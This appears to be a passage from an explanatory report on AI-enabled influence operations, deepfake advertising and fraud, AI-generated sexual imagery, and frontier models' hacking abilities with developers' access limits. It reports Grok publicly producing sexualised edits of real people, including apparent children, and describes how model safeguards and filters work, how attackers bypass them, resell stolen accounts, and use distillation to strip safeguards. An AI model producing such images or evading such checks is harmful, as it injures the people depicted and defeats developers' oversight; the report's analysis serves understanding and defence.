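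That last result may seem to conflict with the *Science* trial, in which the most persuasive models were often the least accurate. The results may differ because AISI's participants were trying to learn about a topic, while those in the *Science* trial talked with a model that had to defend one position. AISI also tested beliefs about a fixed list of claims, so it could have missed false beliefs about anything else the chatbot mentioned.

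The trials are good evidence that ordinary chatbot use leaves voters no less informed than searching does. They don't show whether using chatbots changed anyone's vote. AISI notes that it studied one country, one election and a few models in short sessions. The models have changed since then. A developer or government that wanted to slant a popular chatbot's answers would also already have the audience that campaigns must pay to reach.

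### What influence operations publish and whom they reach

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert attempt to sway public opinion. An operation that publishes a lot may not reach many people, and those it does reach may not change their minds. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an operation around the 2016 US election. At its height, 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week, which reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1 per cent of Twitter users received 70 per cent of the exposure there, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which those measures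 could miss.

The best evidence of what AI adds to such an operation comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the published articles sometimes included the model's notes about its instructions, such as a request for a cynical tone about the US government.

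After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. The researchers left the two months before the change out of this comparison because output had dropped. They can't rule out that the operators also hired more people or changed their plans in some other way.

The site also began using a wider range of sources, including mainstream outlets whose articles the model could slant. To measure variety, Wack and colleagues calculated the entropy of each article, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the article about each of 28 topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics, but the site didn't necessarily cover more topics overall. The wider range of sources is better evidence that it did.

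In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets persuaded readers, and the differences in persuasiveness and in the site's credibility were not statistically significant. The AI therefore seems to have increased output without making the articles more or less convincing. However, the survey gave participants the articles to read, whereas the site had to attract its own readers.

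DC Weekly reached a large audience at least once, when tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But that story was one of about a dozen that the operation had carefully invented. The site's thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make it look like a working newspaper, so another thousand might have added very little influence.

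Operators of such sites still make obvious mistakes. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found leaked instructions to the model on 50 of the 84 websites in one campaign, which suggests that many of the articles went online without anyone reading them first.

### Threat reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for influence operations and rates how far their material spread. It uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay on one platform and don't spread, to 6. In June 2026 it described two operations that probably came from China. One posed as Americans who blamed data centres for high electricity prices, and the other drew cartoons against US tariffs. Both scored 1, according to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network*. The data-centre group had also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions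 on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, but its posts still didn't spread.

In October OpenAI reported its first high-impact cases. A Russian and an Iranian campaign scored 4 and 5 out of 6, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT and fake journalists to place propaganda in real media outlets. These outlets already had readers and some of their trust, so the operators didn't need to build an audience. The ratings measure spread, not changes in opinion.

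Google's reports have mostly described AI making propagandists more productive. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that propagandists had used its Gemini models for research, articles and translation, but that it had not found the resulting content online. It also described a pro-Russian campaign that probably cloned real journalists' voices. According to SecurityBrief, Google said in September that it had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

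Two months later, Google reported that a contractor was building a platform to manage more than 100,000 accounts. It used virtual phones and AI agents to run thousands of fake people, according to TechRadar. This is strong evidence that someone is willing to pay for automated influence on a large scale. The published report doesn't give the number of real people who saw the posts, so it doesn't show that the accounts persuaded anyone. If the fake accounts mainly followed one another, they could exchange millions of messages without reaching any voters.

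As with intrusion reports, each company sees only part of the activity, so these reports probably miss some of the more capable operations. The companies may also catch some campaigns before they can spread, which would make the average campaign look weaker than it might have become.

### Could AI personas fake public agreement?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that the main danger is a "swarm" of AI personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. A swarm could make an opinion look popular even if none of its members were especially persuasive. People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is reasonable when those others decided independently. But if 20 strangers in a discussion agree and one operator controls 16 of them, the reader thinks there are 20 independent opinions when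 there are at most five.

Some operations already seem to aim to distort how common certain views appear. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people who make or fight online propaganda in Taiwan and India. Those fighting it in Taiwan saw outright deception as one part of this broader effort. AI helped propagandists work across languages and avoid detection. In Axios's *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator said that AI also makes it affordable for more companies to sell propaganda services.

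The main reply is that AI makes messages easier to produce but doesn't create more attention or trust. A new account has no followers, and a platform's software may never show its posts to anyone. If people come to expect fake accounts, they may also trust strangers less and rely more on friends, known journalists and established outlets. Schroeder and colleagues accept that this could limit the harm. They present their predictions as conditional and don't report a measured case of a swarm changing public opinion.

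This reply is weaker where an operator doesn't need a large audience. In a forum or comment thread, people read replies from accounts they have never heard of, as they did in the Reddit experiment. A few hundred personas could harass one journalist or local politician out of public life. Operators can also fill the web with false articles in the hope that developers will train future models on them. Schroeder and colleagues think the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network does this, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. This is good evidence that the articles are meant for models, but it doesn't show how much they have changed any model's answers.

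*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, treats fully developed swarms as a plausible near-future threat. It proposes that researchers look for signs of them, such as personas that persist, divide up tasks and adapt to replies. Platforms can see who views each post, so they could measure how many real people those personas reach better than outside researchers could.

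## Counts and cases of synthetic content in elections, fraud and sexual abuse

Synthetic content harms different people depending on its use. A political advertisement can mislead voters about a candidate, and a fake used for fraud can cost the person who believes it a lot of money. A sexual image harms the person it shows, whether or not anyone believes it is real. A count that works for one of these uses can therefore miss most of the harm in another.

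### Advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Candidates, parties and political groups in the 2026 midterm elections openly paid to show synthetic content to American voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted these advertisements as the campaign went on.

To find political advertisements that use AI, the Wesleyan Media Project follows news reports, searches for advertisements that disclose their use of AI, and has its own coders flag suspicious visuals, which the team then tries to confirm (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It takes an estimate of spending on each advertisement from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising.

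| Date of count | Advertisements found | Estimated spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| After the election | Not reported | At least $187 million | Not reported |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the October figures from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), and the final total from NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. For the whole 2024 election cycle, the group identified less than $50,000 of such spending.

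The group calls its totals an undercount. Its directors explain in Salon (2026) that some sponsors use AI only to improve the look of a scene, which can be indistinguishable from ordinary editing. Coders catch a fake Barack Obama patting a candidate on the back much more easily than a generated crowd. The count depends on coders recognizing AI content, and they will probably miss more of it as the technology improves.

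Part of the growth during 2026 came from closer searching, since the coders had only just started work in May. Closer searching may also explain part of the increase since 2024, because the group described its AI count as a new line of analysis in 2026. But it could hardly explain a more than 3,700-fold increase, from under $50,000 to $187 million.

Actual spending on advertisements that use AI is at least as high as these totals, but spending on deception may be lower. The totals include the full cost of showing an advertisement even if AI made only one harmless background. They also include obvious jokes, such as a giant Trojan horse with a banner reading "definitely not communism".

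The reported disclaimer rate is probably too high, because a disclaimer makes an advertisement easier to find. Suppose sponsors make 1,000 AI advertisements and label 100 of them. If researchers find 90 per cent of the labelled ones and 10 per cent of the others, they will have 90 of each and report that half carry a label, when the true share is a tenth. This could also explain some of the fall from 48 to 27 per cent. As the coders found more unlabelled advertisements, the rate would have dropped even if sponsors had labelled the same share throughout.

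### Real posts in an invented performance

An advertisement by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign organisation for the Senate, is hard to classify as simply true or false. In it, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to stand in front of a Texas flag and read out social media posts, including one that calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico wrote the posts years earlier but never filmed the video, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

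The fake Talarico also comments on the posts, beaming as he says "So true. So true." IBTimes UK reports that the real Talarico never made these comments. The committee defended the video as Talarico's "own words", which is accurate for the posts but not for the comments. A voter who looked up the posts would find them and might reasonably conclude that the whole video was authentic. The invented part changes the posts' meaning by making Talarico appear to still delight in statements he made years ago.

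The words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a lower corner of the video. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, thought most people would not immediately realise that it was fake. Even with a prominent label, viewers would have had to work out which words were real.

### Why lost elections don't measure the advertisements' effect

More than 90 per cent of the $187 million supported Republicans, and many of those candidates lost. NHPR reports that the advertisements did not sway voters, but it relies on the opinions of analysts and strategists. Earlier in the year, strategists had told Reuters that such advertisements appeared to be effective, but neither group had measured the effect.

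Measuring the advertisements' effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without them. A candidate who lost by five points but would otherwise have lost by six has benefited. Nearly all the spending supported one party, so in a bad year for that party, many candidates who used AI advertisements would lose even if every advertisement had helped slightly. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to take risks.

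Election results can be a misleading measure of whether synthetic content works, as Ken Paxton's campaign in Texas shows. In the Republican primary, an advertisement for Paxton showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Cornyn's side replied with an AI advertisement about Paxton's alleged infidelity. Paxton won, so judging by the result alone, the technique worked for him and failed for Cornyn. Paxton's campaign and supporters then made several deepfakes of Talarico, who beat him in the general election, so by the same measure the technique failed for Paxton too.

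Any effect is also likely to be too small to see in an election result. The study that compared the costs of chatbots and advertising assumed that a YouTube advertisement had a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points. A better test would randomly assign some areas to the AI version of an advertisement, others to a conventional version with the same message, and others to neither. That would also separate the effect of the synthetic images from the effect of the attack.

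Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, said before the election that there was scant evidence that AI advertisements influence how people vote. In The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, he adds that they may help with fundraising and mobilising supporters, and that attack advertisements could backfire on their makers. AI advertisements may matter more for their low cost, which could let campaigns show voters many more attacks even if no single one is more persuasive. One maker of campaign advertisements said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

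There is some evidence that the advertisements at least deceived people. In a Scripps News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 43 per cent said they had seen something in a political advertisement that they thought was real until they learned that AI had made it. This figure leaves out anyone who was deceived and never found out, though some respondents may have misremembered what they first thought. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more worried that voters will start to dismiss real recordings, a problem known as the liar's dividend.

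### The Arup video call

Harm is easier to establish in fraud because the victim has sent money. The best-known deepfake fraud took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm.

The fraud began with a message to an employee in the finance department. It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK and asked for help with a secret transaction. The employee at first suspected phishing.

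The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call. The employee thought they recognised the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, but everyone else on the call was fake. According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, and the fakes gave instructions but did not hold a real conversation with the employee. After the call, the fraudsters continued by message.

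The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. AMAC's *AI Scams Target Seniors* reports that, according to Arup's chief information officer, nobody had compromised the company's systems. The fraudsters did not need to, because the employee had authority to send the money.

The video call worked because people use calls to check suspicious messages. The employee had doubted the written request, but seeing familiar faces on the call seemed to remove that doubt. Calling the chief financial officer on a number the company already had would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

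The case shows that prerecorded deepfakes could support a very large theft in early 2024. Smaller thefts of this kind may never become public, because the company may tell only its bank.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest annual figures for the United States. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that it classed as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million. That was 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all reported losses.

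| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all reported losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
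| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money, usually by impersonating an executive or supplier. A theft like Arup's would have made up most of that year's AI-related losses in this category, so a single case could greatly change the category's total from one year to the next. The FBI's published breakdown is also incomplete. All the crime types it lists, including those not shown here, account for only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses.

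The victim describes what happened, and the complaint is assigned a type of crime. It also gets the AI label if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but, as AMAC also points out, the label doesn't mean that anyone examined a recording or established that a model had made it.

The total can therefore be too low or too high. It leaves out losses that victims never reported or didn't realise involved AI. A victim may suspect a strange video call but has almost no way of knowing whether a model wrote a friendly text message. Conversely, someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading program" would mention AI even if the criminals had used none. The $893 million is a minimum for reported losses in complaints that mention AI, but not necessarily for losses that AI helped to cause.

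The FBI argues that total losses to investment fraud, at over $8 billion, demonstrate that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap between that total and the losses victims linked to AI would look the same if most investment fraud involved no AI. The FBI's explanation is plausible for some of the gap, since fraudsters have good reason to use models to write and translate messages, but these figures can't show how much.

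Investment fraud accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses. AMAC describes one such fraud, against Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree who saw a video in which Elon Musk seemed to recommend an investment. The criminals had taken a genuine interview, replaced Musk's voice and adjusted his mouth to match. Beauchamp first paid $248, then put in his retirement savings over several weeks, and lost more than $690,000. The fake video started the fraud, but the later payments probably also depended on what the criminals told him during those weeks.

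People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints and reported 39 per cent of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, roughly four times the average for everyone else. They also report larger losses to internet crime in general, perhaps because they have more savings, so these figures aren't good evidence that older people are more easily fooled by deepfakes.

Some well-known uses of AI account for a small part of the reported losses. In a "distress" scam, a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission issued a new warning in November about cloned voices and faked video calls. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. Money is also a poor measure of some frauds. For example, job applicants may use a false voice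 in an interview to get access to a company's network, and the damage may never appear as a payment.

### Sexual images made with Grok

Financial loss is an even worse measure of the harm from sexual abuse, and would make it seem one of the least serious uses of AI. The FBI labelled 214 complaints about crimes against children as AI-related in 2025, with reported losses of $9,866.

The largest public episode began at the end of December 2025 on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs other people had posted. Many asked it to remove a woman's clothes, put her in a bikini or change her pose. Grok posted the results publicly, often beneath the original photograph. Some of the people in the images appeared to be children.

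The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images Grok had posted and used an AI tool to help classify them. About 65 per cent of the sample counted as sexualised, and 101 images appeared to show sexualised children. The group then applied these shares to all 4.6 million images.

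Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the main estimate is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the classifier, or in judging a person's age from a picture, could add more error to both estimates.

The definition of a sexualised image matters more here than the sampling. The group counted pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so some images may have shown invented people or adults who had asked for the edit themselves. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims or of images made without consent. *The New York Times* used a narrower measure and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised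 images of women in nine days. Both figures suggest abuse on a very large scale, but they cover only what Grok posted publicly on X and miss images that users made in private.

X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January. These authorities had unusually clear evidence because one company had both generated and published the images, whereas investigators may have only the image when someone makes it with a downloaded model.

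### Harm without deception

Most people who saw the Grok images had no reason to think they were real, because users had asked for them in public and the original photograph often appeared just above. Labeling the images as AI-generated would have given viewers no new information.

The images still harmed the people in them. A woman who posts an ordinary photograph has not agreed to let strangers sexualise her body in front of her colleagues, relatives or followers. The image can humiliate or frighten her even if everyone knows it is fake, so she can't undo the harm by proving it false, as a politician might try to do with an invented quotation. Harassers can also use the image to warn her of what will happen if she keeps posting.

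Criminals can also use fakes for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim sends money or more images. Often the criminal first has to trick the victim into sending a real picture, but with an image generator he needs only an ordinary photograph from social media. The victim knows the image is fake but may fear that others will believe it or share it anyway.

The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. This total includes cases involving real images and threats with no image, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributed. The bureau says shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help, so the count also depends on how many come forward.

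### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material online, confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 2,230 of the 2025 videos, or 65 per cent, in the most severe category under UK law.

Its analysts examine material that the public reports and also search for it themselves, so the count depends partly on how much people report and how much the analysts search. Finding one busy forum could also add many videos at once. These factors are unlikely to explain most of a 260-fold increase. Video generators improved greatly over the same period, and offenders who had been making still images could now make realistic clips.

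The count is a minimum, because the charity cannot see what people keep on their own computers or exchange in private groups it cannot access. As generators improve, its analysts may also mistake more AI-made videos for ordinary recordings. The AI count could then level off or fall while the amount of AI-made material kept growing.

This material can harm real children even when it isn't a recording of abuse. Offenders alter ordinary photographs of children they know, or train models on images of past victims to produce new scenes of them. A survivor may then have to live with new images as well as the old ones. When the child in an image is entirely invented, police may spend time trying to identify and rescue someone who doesn't exist.

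## Why hacking ability is hard to limit

To repair a flaw in a program, someone first has to find it. They read the code, spot a mistake, build an input that triggers it and work out how much damage it could do. An attacker does the same work until the last step, which is to write an exploit rather than a patch. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

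Training this ability out of a model would therefore also take it away from defenders. The alternative is to control who uses it and for what. A filter can't determine from some code and a request to find its flaws whether the code belongs to the person asking. It has to assess who they are and what they want, and people can lie about both. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms.

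### What each limit stops and costs

Developers of closed models combine several limits, and each has a cost for defenders.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Requests that the model recognises as harmful | The model also refuses some legitimate security work |
| Filters | Harmful requests and replies that the model's training missed | False alarms interrupt harmless work |
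| Monitoring | Attacks made up of steps that look harmless one at a time | The developer may have to keep customers' data |
| Account bans | People who keep trying | Someone who tests exploits for a living can look like an attacker |
| Vetted access | Use of the riskiest abilities by strangers | Defenders have to apply, and some won't qualify |
| Delayed release | All outside use, for a while | Defenders have to wait too |

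OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI's software wrote the requests to defeat earlier models. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

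That calculation leaves out the filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. One filter tracks activity inside the neural network as the model writes. If the activity resembles patterns that precede harmful content, the filter pauses the reply while another program checks it. Another filter sorts conversations by topic and sends those about hacking to a slower model, which decides whether to block the reply.

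When a filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker model answers it, so the conversation can continue. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, including those flagged for biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model. Attackers presumably make up a far smaller share of its customers, so most of the people affected were probably doing nothing wrong.

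Testers have bypassed the safeguards on leading models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic think some ways around them will probably always exist. Anthropic therefore aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them widely. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement, such as bans and stricter settings for suspicious accounts, "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were already getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

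### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI decides how tightly to restrict a model by following its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for dangerous capabilities. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human help.
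- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

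The best evidence for the rating comes from tests on a widely used browser and operating system, which OpenAI did not name. Astra got a goal, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that the build it had tested lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

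Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it may have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used an old one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used two zero-days.

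The rating was a sensible choice, even though one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, as OpenAI acknowledges in its report. Tests can miss abilities that better tools would reveal, and underrating the model would probably have been worse than overrating it. Astra's later success on AISI's hardest simulated network also supports the rating, although nobody was defending that network.

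The public version of Astra blocks large-scale searches for flaws by agents and the development of multi-step exploits. Vetted defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, which loosens these restrictions. In OpenAI's tests of defensive tasks, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and Daybreak Blue completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks like those companies commission on their own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Defenders without access to Daybreak Blue can therefore get very little help with either task.

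Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced hacking requests. A higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI says thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use the two tiers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had faced the same choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

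In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Both companies' programmes are still small by that measure.

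The partners had this level of ability to themselves for only about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the filters on hacking. OpenAI later released Astra similarly, with a restricted version for the public and a less restricted one for people it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar split for the company's current models.

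In August Anthropic added an option for customers to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't instruct the model directly or ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That seems right, but a list of flaws would also help an attacker who scanned someone else's code, so Anthropic still has to check who owns the code.

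Vetting also fails if an approved person shares their access. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders was using it within weeks of the launch of Glasswing, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use it for attacks.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals also use closed models through hacked cloud accounts. Help Net Security reports that this has cost victims as much as $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers" resell this access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. For comparison, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch.

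A stolen account weakens the limits that depend on identity. The requests appear to come from an established customer with an ordinary history, so the developer's monitoring takes longer to flag misuse. A ban mainly hurts the victim, and the criminal can then buy another account.

A criminal who steals an ordinary account, such as a standard Astra account, gets free computing and a false identity, but the model's refusals and filters still apply. A vetted defender's account is much more useful to a criminal because the developer has already loosened its restrictions. This is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

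### Open-weight models, four to seven months behind

All of these limits except trained refusals work only while the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

By contrast, the developer of a closed model can even withdraw it. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and that Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. It later restored both. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it without warning. This is a good argument for open models, since nobody can take away a copy that a defender has downloaded.

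Limits on closed models can hold back an ability for longer if open models take longer to match it. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. For each open model, AISI looked for a leading closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best at hacking even then. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open model on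 each test, and others may be further behind.

AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. The lag also seems to depend on the skill, since Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after the first closed model did but couldn't write a complete browser exploit.

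If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for Astra, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against such forecasts, because its estimate doesn't show whether open models can repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. When an open model catches up, it may be cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

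Releasing a closed model may shorten the lag, because rivals can use its answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he represents companies that would benefit from action against copying. His technical point is still sound, so even the restricted public version of a model can help rivals build an unrestricted one.

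### Using the head start

The main counterargument is that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Companies can scan their own code before release, including code that outsiders can't see. One patch can protect everyone who uses the program. If the companies with the best models give defenders access first, they have months to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability.

Companies that fix their own code have produced the best results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal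 Security Issues* (2026).

Progress has been much slower on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The table gives the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for its search of open-source projects.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
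| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so they aren't all among the confirmed flaws. In May, 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported had a patch, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the project was only a month old. In November, about 12 per cent of the reported flaws had a patch. The two figures cover different mixes of flaws, and many of the reports counted in November were recent. Still, repair has not caught up with discovery. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

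*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records and compared that number with all 37,966 possible flaws. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Still, only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

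VulnCheck also notes that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the discoveries were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. Attackers could equally have used so few because defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the project's purpose.

Its criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to them. They decided that 19 were not security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but those firms count any real flaw, even one that a maintainer considers harmless. Minor or mistaken findings burden defenders more than attackers, because a maintainer has to read every report in case one is serious, while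 an attacker can run exploits automatically and keep whichever one works.

### Patches that arrive late or never

A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's count of 629 doesn't include that step. A rough calculation shows how much it matters:

share of openings closed = share of flaws found × share of those patched × share of users who install the patch

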